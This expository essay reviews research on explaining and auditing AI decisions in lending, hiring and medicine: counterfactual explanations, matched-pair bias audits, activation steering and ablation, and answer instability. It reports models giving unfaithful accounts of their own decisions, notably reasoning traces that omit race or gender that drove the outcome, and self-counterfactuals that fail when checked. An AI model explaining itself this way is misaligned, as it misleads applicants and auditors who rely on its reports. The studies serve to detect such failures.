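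A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. An analyst looks for such an explanation by changing some inputs, holding the rest constant and rerunning the model to see whether a small change reverses the decision.

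Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. The EU Court of Justice later took a similar position in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A counterfactual confirmed by rerunning the model is true of that model, even if the model's criteria are foolish. Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. If a model favored Capricorns, an accurate counterfactual would cite the applicant's date of birth, which is what the applicant needs to know.

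The weakness of counterfactual explanations is that the lender chooses which ones to report. Miller's model might have approved the loan at an income of $95,000, with a credit score above 700, or under a different name. All three statements can be true, and a lender that reports only the income has told the truth but left out the most important fact, that a different name could have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. That helps when lenders are honest, but it does not make a lender look for counterfactuals that would embarrass it.

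### Asking the model

The cheapest method is to ask the model to explain itself. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* illustrates the difficulty with an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first the clinic uses a points rule:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Abnormal heart tracing | +1 |
| Raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) | +1 |
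| Age over 65 | +0.5 |
| Clear non-cardiac cause | −1 |

A clinic sends patients with at least 2 points to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5, so anyone can see that the troponin result changed the decision. The clinic then adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would happen if the troponin result were normal and everything else stayed the same, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. The answer sounds reasonable but gives the doctor nothing definite to check.

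Researchers can check such answers by asking the model for a counterfactual and then submitting the altered case to the same model in a fresh conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* with seven language models and three simplified tasks: predicting whether somebody earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could run each model on every case and find the smallest change that would reverse any given answer.

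When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually proposed a change that reversed their answer but was much larger than necessary. The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed reversed its answer every time, but they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the whole range of cases on the housing task and 50% on the heart task. Asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 often proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This is like telling Miller that the bank would approve the loan for a millionaire. Across all the models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers matched a smallest sufficient change.

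When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers were wrong. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36%. Exact matches rose to 14.9% overall, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. An applicant who followed such advice could raise their income to the suggested figure and still be refused.

In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. Instructing it to do so raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behavior in a separate conversation. They also tested two other explanations for the failures. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable answers were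 not the main cause. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, since the reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. They found that a model's answer to its own counterfactual depended heavily on whether the conversation still contained the original answer and the request for a counterfactual. A lender that checked an explanation in the same chat could therefore get a misleading confirmation.

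These models are old, and newer ones may predict their own behavior better. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its score, but seven models are too few to settle the question. A lender could also avoid the problem by having software rerun the model on candidate changes to the input until one changes the output. The explanation would still be output-based, but it would rely on a measurement instead of the model's prediction.

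### Language models as explainers of credit scores

In a mixed lending system, a statistical model might make the decision and a language model might only write the letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained two credit models on 24 features, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The logistic regression's formula gives each feature's contribution directly; for XGBoost, they used SHAP as the reference. They then asked three language models about 500 loans.

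When the language models were given the correct ranking of features, they copied it almost perfectly. The only mistake in 3,000 outputs was "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". The results were very different when the models saw only the borrower's details and the predicted risk and had to name the four most important features themselves. A US denial letter normally gives about the same number of reasons. The table shows the average share of the four features that matched the reference, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

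| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four features at random would match 16.7% on average. Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse on the logistic regression, and Claude named none of the correct four for 381 of the 500 loans. Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. The letters might therefore have sounded sensible to a credit analyst while giving the wrong reasons.

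The XGBoost figures need some caution because they measure agreement with SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues give reasons to doubt SHAP. The logistic regression figures do not have this problem. A more capable language model might score higher, but it would still lack information, because many credit models that weigh the features differently could give the same risk estimate for the same borrower. A lender should give the language model the actual reasons and use it to word the explanation.

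### Two rules that agree on every tested case

An investigator who has many decisions to study can face the same shortage of information. Suppose a lender uses one of two rules. The income rule approves anyone who earns at least $80,000. The ZIP code rule approves anyone who lives in the north of the city, regardless of income. The investigator has the first four cases below.

| Applicant | Income | Area | Income rule | ZIP code rule |
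|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | North | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | $95,000 | North | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | $60,000 | South | Deny | Deny |
| 4 | $45,000 | South | Deny | Deny |
| 5 (untested) | $110,000 | South | Approve | Deny |
| 6 (untested) | $50,000 | North | Deny | Approve |

Both rules fit all four tested cases, so the decisions cannot show which one the lender uses, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Another thousand cases would not help if every high earner lived in the north and every low earner in the south. Explanations such as "insufficient income" would not help either, because applicant 3's income is low whichever rule the lender uses, but under the ZIP code rule it is not the reason for the decision.

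But a single well-chosen test shows which rule the lender uses. The investigator can resubmit applicant 3's file with a northern address and everything else unchanged. The lender will approve the application if it uses the ZIP code rule and deny it again if it uses the income rule.

### How far the second premise holds

The second premise is false if it means that no account built from inputs and outputs can show what a decision depended on. The ZIP code test is a counterexample. If the investigator changes only one fact and the output changes, then the output depended on that fact. Matched-pair audits use the same logic. Such a test provides the kind of causal basis that Regulation B and the GDPR require, without anyone looking inside the model.

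If the software draws its answer at random, two runs can differ by chance, so the investigator should compare probabilities or repeat each version many times. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. For example, a model might deny any loan above 80% of a house's value and also deny anyone with a credit score below 700. If Miller fails both conditions, correcting only one leaves the denial in place. A careless investigator would conclude that neither matters, but correcting both together would reveal their effect.

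The evidence supports a weak reading of the premise, in which the explanations people usually receive are unreliable and direct tests cover only the questions somebody asks. Self-explanations and SHAP shares often fail when researchers check them against the model's behavior. Direct tests are much better, but they leave three gaps.

First, testing some inputs leaves the model's behavior on others uncertain. An application with 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible versions, and free text has far more. A test on Miller's file shows how the model handles that file, but it may be a poor guide to an applicant with a different job, debts and county, because facts can interact. This matters less for explaining one denial than for correcting the system.

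A more serious gap is that tests can miss factors nobody suspects. The investigator tested the address because ZIP codes are a familiar worry in lending. If the model instead reacts to the name of a money-transfer company on a bank statement, or to how an applicant formats dates, tests planned in advance may miss it. LIME's discovery of "Posting" shows that a broad search through the inputs can sometimes find a factor nobody expected. But LIME could find that word because it was one of the pieces the method removed and restored, and a search can only cover pieces that somebody has defined.

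Finally, inputs and outputs don't show how a model gets from one to the other. One model might infer an applicant's race from the name and county and then lower the applicant's score. Another might attach the same penalty directly to those names and counties without inferring race. If the two models agree on every possible input, no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. The strong reading is therefore correct on this point. But each applicant would get the same result from either model, and Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how the factors combined. Knowing the process would mostly help an engineer who wants to change the model, or anyone trying to predict how it will behave after further training.

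## Bias that equal outcomes do not reveal

Dana Miller may suspect that the lender's model reacted to the name on the application. A matched-pair audit can test this by submitting cases that are identical except for one trait, such as the name, and comparing the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann ran such an audit on the mortgage task and found almost no difference between applicants with typically Black and typically White names. They then examined the model's activations and concluded that it had a racial bias the audit had missed. If they are right, their study strongly supports the third premise, that equal outcomes can conceal bias.

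People use the word "bias" for several things that can occur separately:

- Unequal outcomes. The model treats one group worse than another when everything else in the file is the same.
- Group information in the activations. Somebody who reads the activations can tell which group an applicant's name suggests.
- Group information that causes decisions. Changing or removing that information inside the model would change what it decides.

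Finding group information in a model's activations does not show that the information affects the model's decisions. The activations for "Dana Miller" must differ from those for "Tamika Williams" because the texts differ, and a model that couldn't tell the two names apart could not address a letter to the right person. A loan officer also notices an applicant's name, which may or may not affect the officer's decision.

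### Audits that found unequal outcomes

Many audits find bias without looking inside the model. One of the largest, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), tested medical advice. Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

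*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in an earlier, smaller version of the study. Each model decided whether the patient was urgent, how much testing to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. The researchers compared its answers with its answers to a control version of the case that left out the patient's background. The differences were largest for mental health assessments. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, and those were about 3%.

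In the full study, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. The models were also more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients.

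Some of these differences might be defensible. For example, a doctor could have good reasons to ask a homeless patient about mental health. It is harder to see why income should affect whether the same symptoms call for a scan. UCSF notes that changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this did not solve the problem.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. Both models are now old, and these results may not apply to current ones.

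*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect with ten models and 100 invented cases of stomach and bowel complaints. Describing a patient as Black and homeless multiplied the odds of a mental health referral by 1.63. If a model would otherwise refer 20% of patients, this description raises the share to about 29%.

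Audits can also find bias in an unexpected direction, or none. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took records from 205 real emergency patients and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they dropped patients with too much missing data, 2,280 versions remained. Seven models rated each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The table shows the difference in average rating between the groups that each model rated most and least urgent.

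| Model | Group with the lowest priority | Gap in average rating | Any significant difference by race or sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | White men | 0.66 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | American Indian men | 0.63 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Asian men and White men | 0.57 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | American Indian men and women | 0.30 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Black men | 0.08 | No |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian men | 0.07 | No |
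| Llama 3.1 70B | White men | 0.06 | Yes |

Two of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested showed no significant difference, and White men came last or joint last in only three. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that every model was significantly biased and that White men were always the least preferred group. Some of the other models still had gaps that are large for emergency care. GPT-4o-mini rated Native Hawaiian women two-thirds of a level more urgent than White men with the same symptoms. Asking it to reason step by step cut its largest gap to about 0.2 of a level.

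Removing names may not solve the problem for a lender or employer, because a model can infer ethnicity from other details. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, differing only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. When asked to guess the applicant's ethnicity, the models scored at least 0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 when the list of languages was removed.

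That shows only that the information was available, but the outcomes differed too. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those typical of Malay and Indian applicants tended to do worst. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points. Some of the details could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club might suggest technical skill, so Tan and colleagues also compared résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that required no particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tested.

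Asking the models to give reasons before deciding slightly increased the average gap in the résumé study, but the effect varied between models, and none of the statistical tests for a consistent direction was significant. In Lee and colleagues' triage test, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gaps. Employers cannot assume that requiring a model to give reasons will make it fairer.

### Equal approval rates in the mortgage study

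Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications in the same format as Miller's. The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was one of 15 typically Black names in one and one of 15 typically White names in the other. Gemma-3-12B-IT decided each application. The researchers took whichever of "A" or "B" had the higher logit as its decision, so no random draw affected the result.

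Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, with Gemma approving only the applicant with the White name in 12 and only the applicant with the Black name in 10. If each of these pairs were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time (the study's p-value of 0.83). The gap between the two logits, a measure of how strongly Gemma favored one answer, was also nearly the same for both groups.

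With 1,500 pairs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 percentage points in favor of Black names to 0.7 points in favor of White names. A larger racial gap is unlikely for this prompt and this mix of applicants.

However, the equal averages do not show that a different name would have reversed the decision in each of those 22 pairs. If Miller's application were in one of them, the name would have been part of the reason for the denial, even though Gemma treated the two groups alike overall. The individual name might be responsible rather than the race it suggests. Either way, an auditor can find these pairs by comparing the decisions within each pair, without access to the activations.

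Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for racial information inside Gemma. For every pair, they took the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, and subtracted one applicant's from the other's. They averaged the results over all $N$ pairs at each layer $\ell$:

$$\mu^{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\ell}_{i,B}-h^{\ell}_{i,W}\right)$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{i,B}$ and $h^{\ell}_{i,W}$ are the activations for the Black-named and White-named applicants in pair $i$. Averaging mostly cancels out the quirks of single names, so the difference vector $\mu^{\ell}$ captures whatever separates the Black names as a group from the White names. That could be race, but it could also be another difference between the two lists of 15 names, such as how common the names are.

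The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the final layer, then fell to about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this to mean that the model amplifies racial information but learns not to use it, with the final layer acting as a last safeguard.

The growth in the difference vector is weak evidence that Gemma gives race special treatment, despite the figure of 1,200. The paper also reports that the vector was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where the difference starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so it grew roughly in step with the rest of Gemma's activations between those layers. The drop at the end may also have an ordinary explanation. Transformers usually rescale their activations after the last layer, and a measurement taken after that step would show a much shorter vector for any kind of information.

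### Steering the decisions

To find out whether this information could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations and seeing whether the output changes:

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell}=h^{\ell}+d\,\alpha\,\mu^{\ell}$$

The direction $d$ is +1 to push an application toward the average for Black names and −1 to push it toward the average for White names. The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 5 to 40, with zero as the baseline. The experiment used 100 randomly chosen pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 of the applicants with White names and 31 of those with Black names.

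Pushing the 32 approved White-named applications toward the Black average had little effect in early or late layers. In layers 18 to 24, at strength 40, it turned almost all the approvals into denials. Tripathy and Buckmann planned four tests to see whether the effect worked in both directions.

| Original decision | Direction of the push | Reported result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Toward Black names | Nearly all became denials |
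| Black name, approved | Toward White names | Unclear |
| White name, denied | Toward Black names | Few became approvals |
| Black name, denied | Toward White names | Few became approvals |

The paper concludes that the hidden bias is asymmetric, because a push toward Black names caused denials while a push toward White names did not cause approvals. But the first result concerns turning approvals into denials, and the second concerns turning denials into approvals. Gemma denied about 73% of applications before any push, so a push in either direction might turn approvals into denials merely by disrupting the model.

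The approved applications with Black names would settle the matter. If a push toward White names left them approved, confusion would be an unlikely explanation. If it also turned them into denials, the effect would have little to do with being Black. The paper's description of its appendix figure lists denied Black applicants twice and omits approved Black applicants. One of the two entries is probably an error for the approved group, which the study's plan includes. The text reports no significant change "towards approvals" in these cases, but an application that Gemma has already approved cannot change in that direction.

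The result also differed between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had equal approval rates too, but steering had its largest effect on applicants with Black names, and at later layers than in Gemma. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two groups equally, but steering did not reliably change its decisions. At the layers where steering had any effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so Llama would probably have written something else if it had not been restricted to those two letters. Tripathy and Buckmann take this as a sign of incoherent output and warn against reading Llama's result as evidence of robustness.

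The researchers looked for the source of the racial signal in Gemma by applying sparse autoencoders at four layers. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, which people then try to label. The features that differed most between Black and White names had no recognizable connection to race. The information might be spread over many features, or the autoencoders might have been too small to isolate it, with about 16,000 features each.

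### How much the steering results prove

Steering at strength 40 is a very large intervention. The difference vector is the average effect of swapping a White name for a Black one, so strength 1 matches an ordinary change of name. The audit of 1,500 pairs had in effect already tested a change of that size, and approval rates barely moved. If an application's activations have a length of 100, changing the name shifts them by about 1, while steering at strength 40 shifts them by about 40. Steering that strong can change decisions even if an ordinary change of name does not, so its results reveal little about the effect of changing a name.

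A second steering experiment is open to a similar objection. To test whether the long difference vectors in late layers were just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where Gemma was sensitive to steering. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at strength 10, a lower strength than layer 24's own vector had needed. They take this as proof that the late layers hold a strong signal that matters to the decision.

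However, their description of the method does not mention shortening the late vectors to match those of layer 24. A vector about 1,200 long adds a push of about 12,000 at strength 10. To match that at strength 40, layer 24's own vector would have to be 300 long. It is probably shorter, because the difference has only begun to grow there. If it were 100 long, for example, the activations at layer 24 would be about 10,000 long, which is less than the late vector's push. Size alone could then explain why the late vectors worked so well.

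The placebo test also does not control for vector length. Tripathy and Buckmann built placebo vectors from pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. These vectors were much shorter than the main one, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals. Their short length suggests that the main vector reflects a difference between the two groups of names and not just any change of name. But at the same strength setting, a shorter vector steers the model less strongly, so it would probably reverse fewer decisions whatever it represented. A fairer test, which the paper does not describe, would scale the placebo vector or a random vector to the length of the main one.

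The mortgage study therefore shows that a direction in Gemma's activations separates the two groups of names, and that pushing the activations far enough in that direction can change Gemma's decisions. It does not show that this difference causes denials when nobody alters the activations. The equal approval rates are evidence that it rarely does, at least with this prompt.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding a demographic difference vector at the critical layers does not systematically change outcomes. Such a test would need limits on the vector's strength and a comparison with unrelated vectors of the same length. Otherwise a vendor could pass by adding the vector too weakly, and a fair model could fail because the tester added it too strongly.

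The study's warning against relying on a single audit is better supported. Small changes to the prompt or the model's weights brought out unequal treatment, so equal approval rates are evidence only about the exact version tested.

### Bias that returns in a realistic prompt

This can happen without an attack on the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring, using real résumés from the information technology sector and changing the names to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One of the four explicitly ruled out both favoring and harming historically disadvantaged groups.

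When Karvonen and Marks gave four open-weight models a short, simple prompt, the rates at which the models recommended an interview differed by less than 2 percentage points between racial groups. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions against bias stayed in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Gemma-3 12B, which had looked fair in the mortgage study, also became biased.

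Whenever a significant gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused these gaps, but removing it made little difference for the commercial models they tested.

The answer format also mattered. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only "Yes" or "No". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, and came back when Karvonen and Marks added the instruction to be highly selective. For this last test they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An auditor who tested only one of these formats could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

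These results support the third premise in one sense, because they show that a model can treat groups equally in one test and unequally in use. But Karvonen and Marks discovered this by comparing outputs, as in any matched-pair audit. Miller's lender should therefore run its audit with the real prompt, documents and approval threshold. It would have learned less from reading the activations of a model answering an unrealistically simple question.

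### What the reasoning traces left out

Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it recommended interviews 10 to 11 points more often for Black and female candidates. They found 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the name and pronouns. None of the reasoning traces for these résumés mentioned race or gender as a factor.

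In one example, a model received the same résumé twice, once under a Black woman's name and once under a White man's. The résumé showed about 20 years of mostly military IT experience. In the woman's trace, the model described the core skills as transferable from government work and recommended an interview. In the man's, it cited the military background, an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies, and rejected the application. A manager who read either trace alone would probably find it reasonable. Only a comparison shows that the model treated the same background as a minor concern for the woman and as grounds for rejecting the man.

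Some of the 63 decisions might have changed anyway if Claude's answers varied from run to run. In those cases, omitting race from the trace would have been accurate. But random variation should favor each group about equally often, so it does not explain a 10-point gap in one direction.

In a broader comparison, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a moderate link between biased traces and biased answers. They gave five small open-weight models questions designed to provoke stereotypes. A typical question describes two people and asks which one committed a crime. The text does not say, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. A correlation of 1 would mean that biased traces and biased answers always went together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was between about 0.30 and 0.56 for age, nationality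 and socioeconomic status, and below 0.6 for every model and type of bias.

The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because two sources of noise would tend to lower the measured one. Rajwal and colleagues used another language model to judge which traces were biased, and it must have made some mistakes. They also counted every wrong answer as biased, including errors unrelated to a stereotype. Even so, an auditor who read only these models' traces would miss many of the biased answers and suspect some that were fine.

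### Removing the information

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether racial and gender information was causing the gaps. Instead of adding more of it, as in the mortgage study, they neutralized what was there. They first ran the open-weight models on a separate set of invented scenarios and found the direction in which the activations for two groups differed, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did. They adjusted that direction for how much each number normally varies and scaled it to a length of 1, giving a vector $u$. Then they changed every activation $v$ as follows:

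$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the averages of the two groups. Suppose the average is 8 for White names and 4 for Black names, so $b$ is 6. An applicant at 7.5 moves down by 1.5, an applicant at 4.5 moves up by 1.5, and both end at 6, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. Karvonen and Marks made this change for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

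The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race only through membership in a college alumni group, such as one for Howard University, a historically Black university. This test was demanding because the researchers had derived the directions from invented scenarios, not from résumés or colleges.

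This is better evidence about cause than the steering results, because the edit moves each applicant's representation to a point between the two groups, close to where normal activations lie, and changes a gap that the model shows in ordinary use. If removing the information removes the gap, the information was probably helping to cause it. A comparison with edits along unrelated directions would strengthen the evidence, since damaging the model in some other way might also shrink the gap.

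The following table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompt.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
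| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. That seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the less favored group would lift the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add at most 6 more, for a total of no more than 12. The edit probably also made this model more lenient for some other reason. A bank that applied a similar edit to its lending model might treat applicants more equally but also approve many loans it would previously have refused, so it would need to recheck the quality of its decisions.

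Internal evidence would be most useful if it could warn a lender about a bias before any audit found it. Karvonen and Marks tested this by looking for race and gender features inside models that appeared fair with the simple prompt, then checking whether those features predicted how biased the same models became with the realistic one. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they could easily have found a pattern that was not there. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

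## Instability across runs, wordings and versions

The third premise also holds that a model can answer the same case differently on different occasions. If Dana Miller's lender submits the application again next month, the decision could change in three ways:

- Across runs. The text is identical, but the model gives a different answer.
- Across wordings. Somebody rephrases the text without changing its meaning, for instance by writing "a yearly income of $84,000" instead of "earns $84,000 a year".
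- Across versions. The developer updates the model, or changes the hardware or software that runs it.

### Measuring stability

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) defines stability as the share of repeated runs on identical text that return the most common answer. With two possible answers, stability is at least 50%. If 14 of 20 runs approve Miller's loan and 6 deny it, stability is 70%. This is close to the expected result at temperature 1, where the invented model approves with probability 0.69.

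A short test can make an unstable model look stable. Suppose a model denies a certain application 5% of the time. The chance that 20 runs all approve it is

$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

so more than a third of such tests would report perfect stability. An auditor would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one denial. Five runs are nearly useless for this purpose. Even a model that gives the minority answer 45% of the time has a 5% chance of giving the majority answer five times in a row.

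A high stability score is also weak evidence of quality. The untuned version of Gemma that approved every mortgage application was perfectly stable. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports a similar result on real credit applications, where two set-ups had fairly high scores while giving almost every applicant the same answer.

### Appeals cases that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested stability on 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would not recognize the case. They then asked three models, 20 times per case at temperature 0, which party should win.

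| Model | Cases with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These figures count a case as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differed, and GPT-4o and Gemini had many cases just below 100% stability. The cases were also unusually hard, so the rates would probably be lower for routine legal questions. Close cases explain only part of the instability, most of which was specific to one model. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 cases, compared with about 12 expected if each model's instability were unrelated to the others'.

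A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not state how many pairs the expert read.

### Measurements from 2026

Those three models date from 2024, but newer ones are also unstable. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven models, each through two online services. Each of the 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met a requirement. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times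 on each of two consecutive days.

The table gives the first day's results through each developer's own service.

| Model | Prompts (of 70) on which the answer changed | Prompts on which the cited passages changed | Chance that two runs give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
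| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

The zeros mean only that no change appeared in five runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answers all day, but its answer to one prompt changed the next day.

One requirement was a study with at least two meters and ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and cited a study that used ten meters. In another, it answered "Not satisfied" and cited a different study in the same document. It answered "Cannot determine" in the other three runs, so its stability on this prompt was 60%.

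Suzuki's employer has built its own system for making such assessments repeatable, which gives it an interest in showing that commercial models' assessments are not. But Suzuki published every response, so others can check the counts.

A language model can accept a similar number of cases each time it runs while changing its decisions on individual cases. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs with the same setup in which GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records. It kept 493 in the first run and 509 in the second, but its decisions differed on 94 records. Similarly, a lender might see the same approval rate every day without noticing that some applicants would have received a different answer on another day.

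Other tests found more stability. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models that graded text at temperature 0 were consistent over five runs at least 95.5% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models built to return a decision instead of prose and found the same choice in 96% to 100% of cases, though it sent each case only twice. Instability depends on the model and the task, so a lender has to measure it on its own applications.

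### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely token at each step, so in exact arithmetic the same text would always produce the same answer. Many services no longer offer this setting. Of the 14 combinations of model and service that Suzuki tested, eight rejected temperature 0 and four accepted it but ignored it. Much of the variation in that study may therefore come from random sampling.

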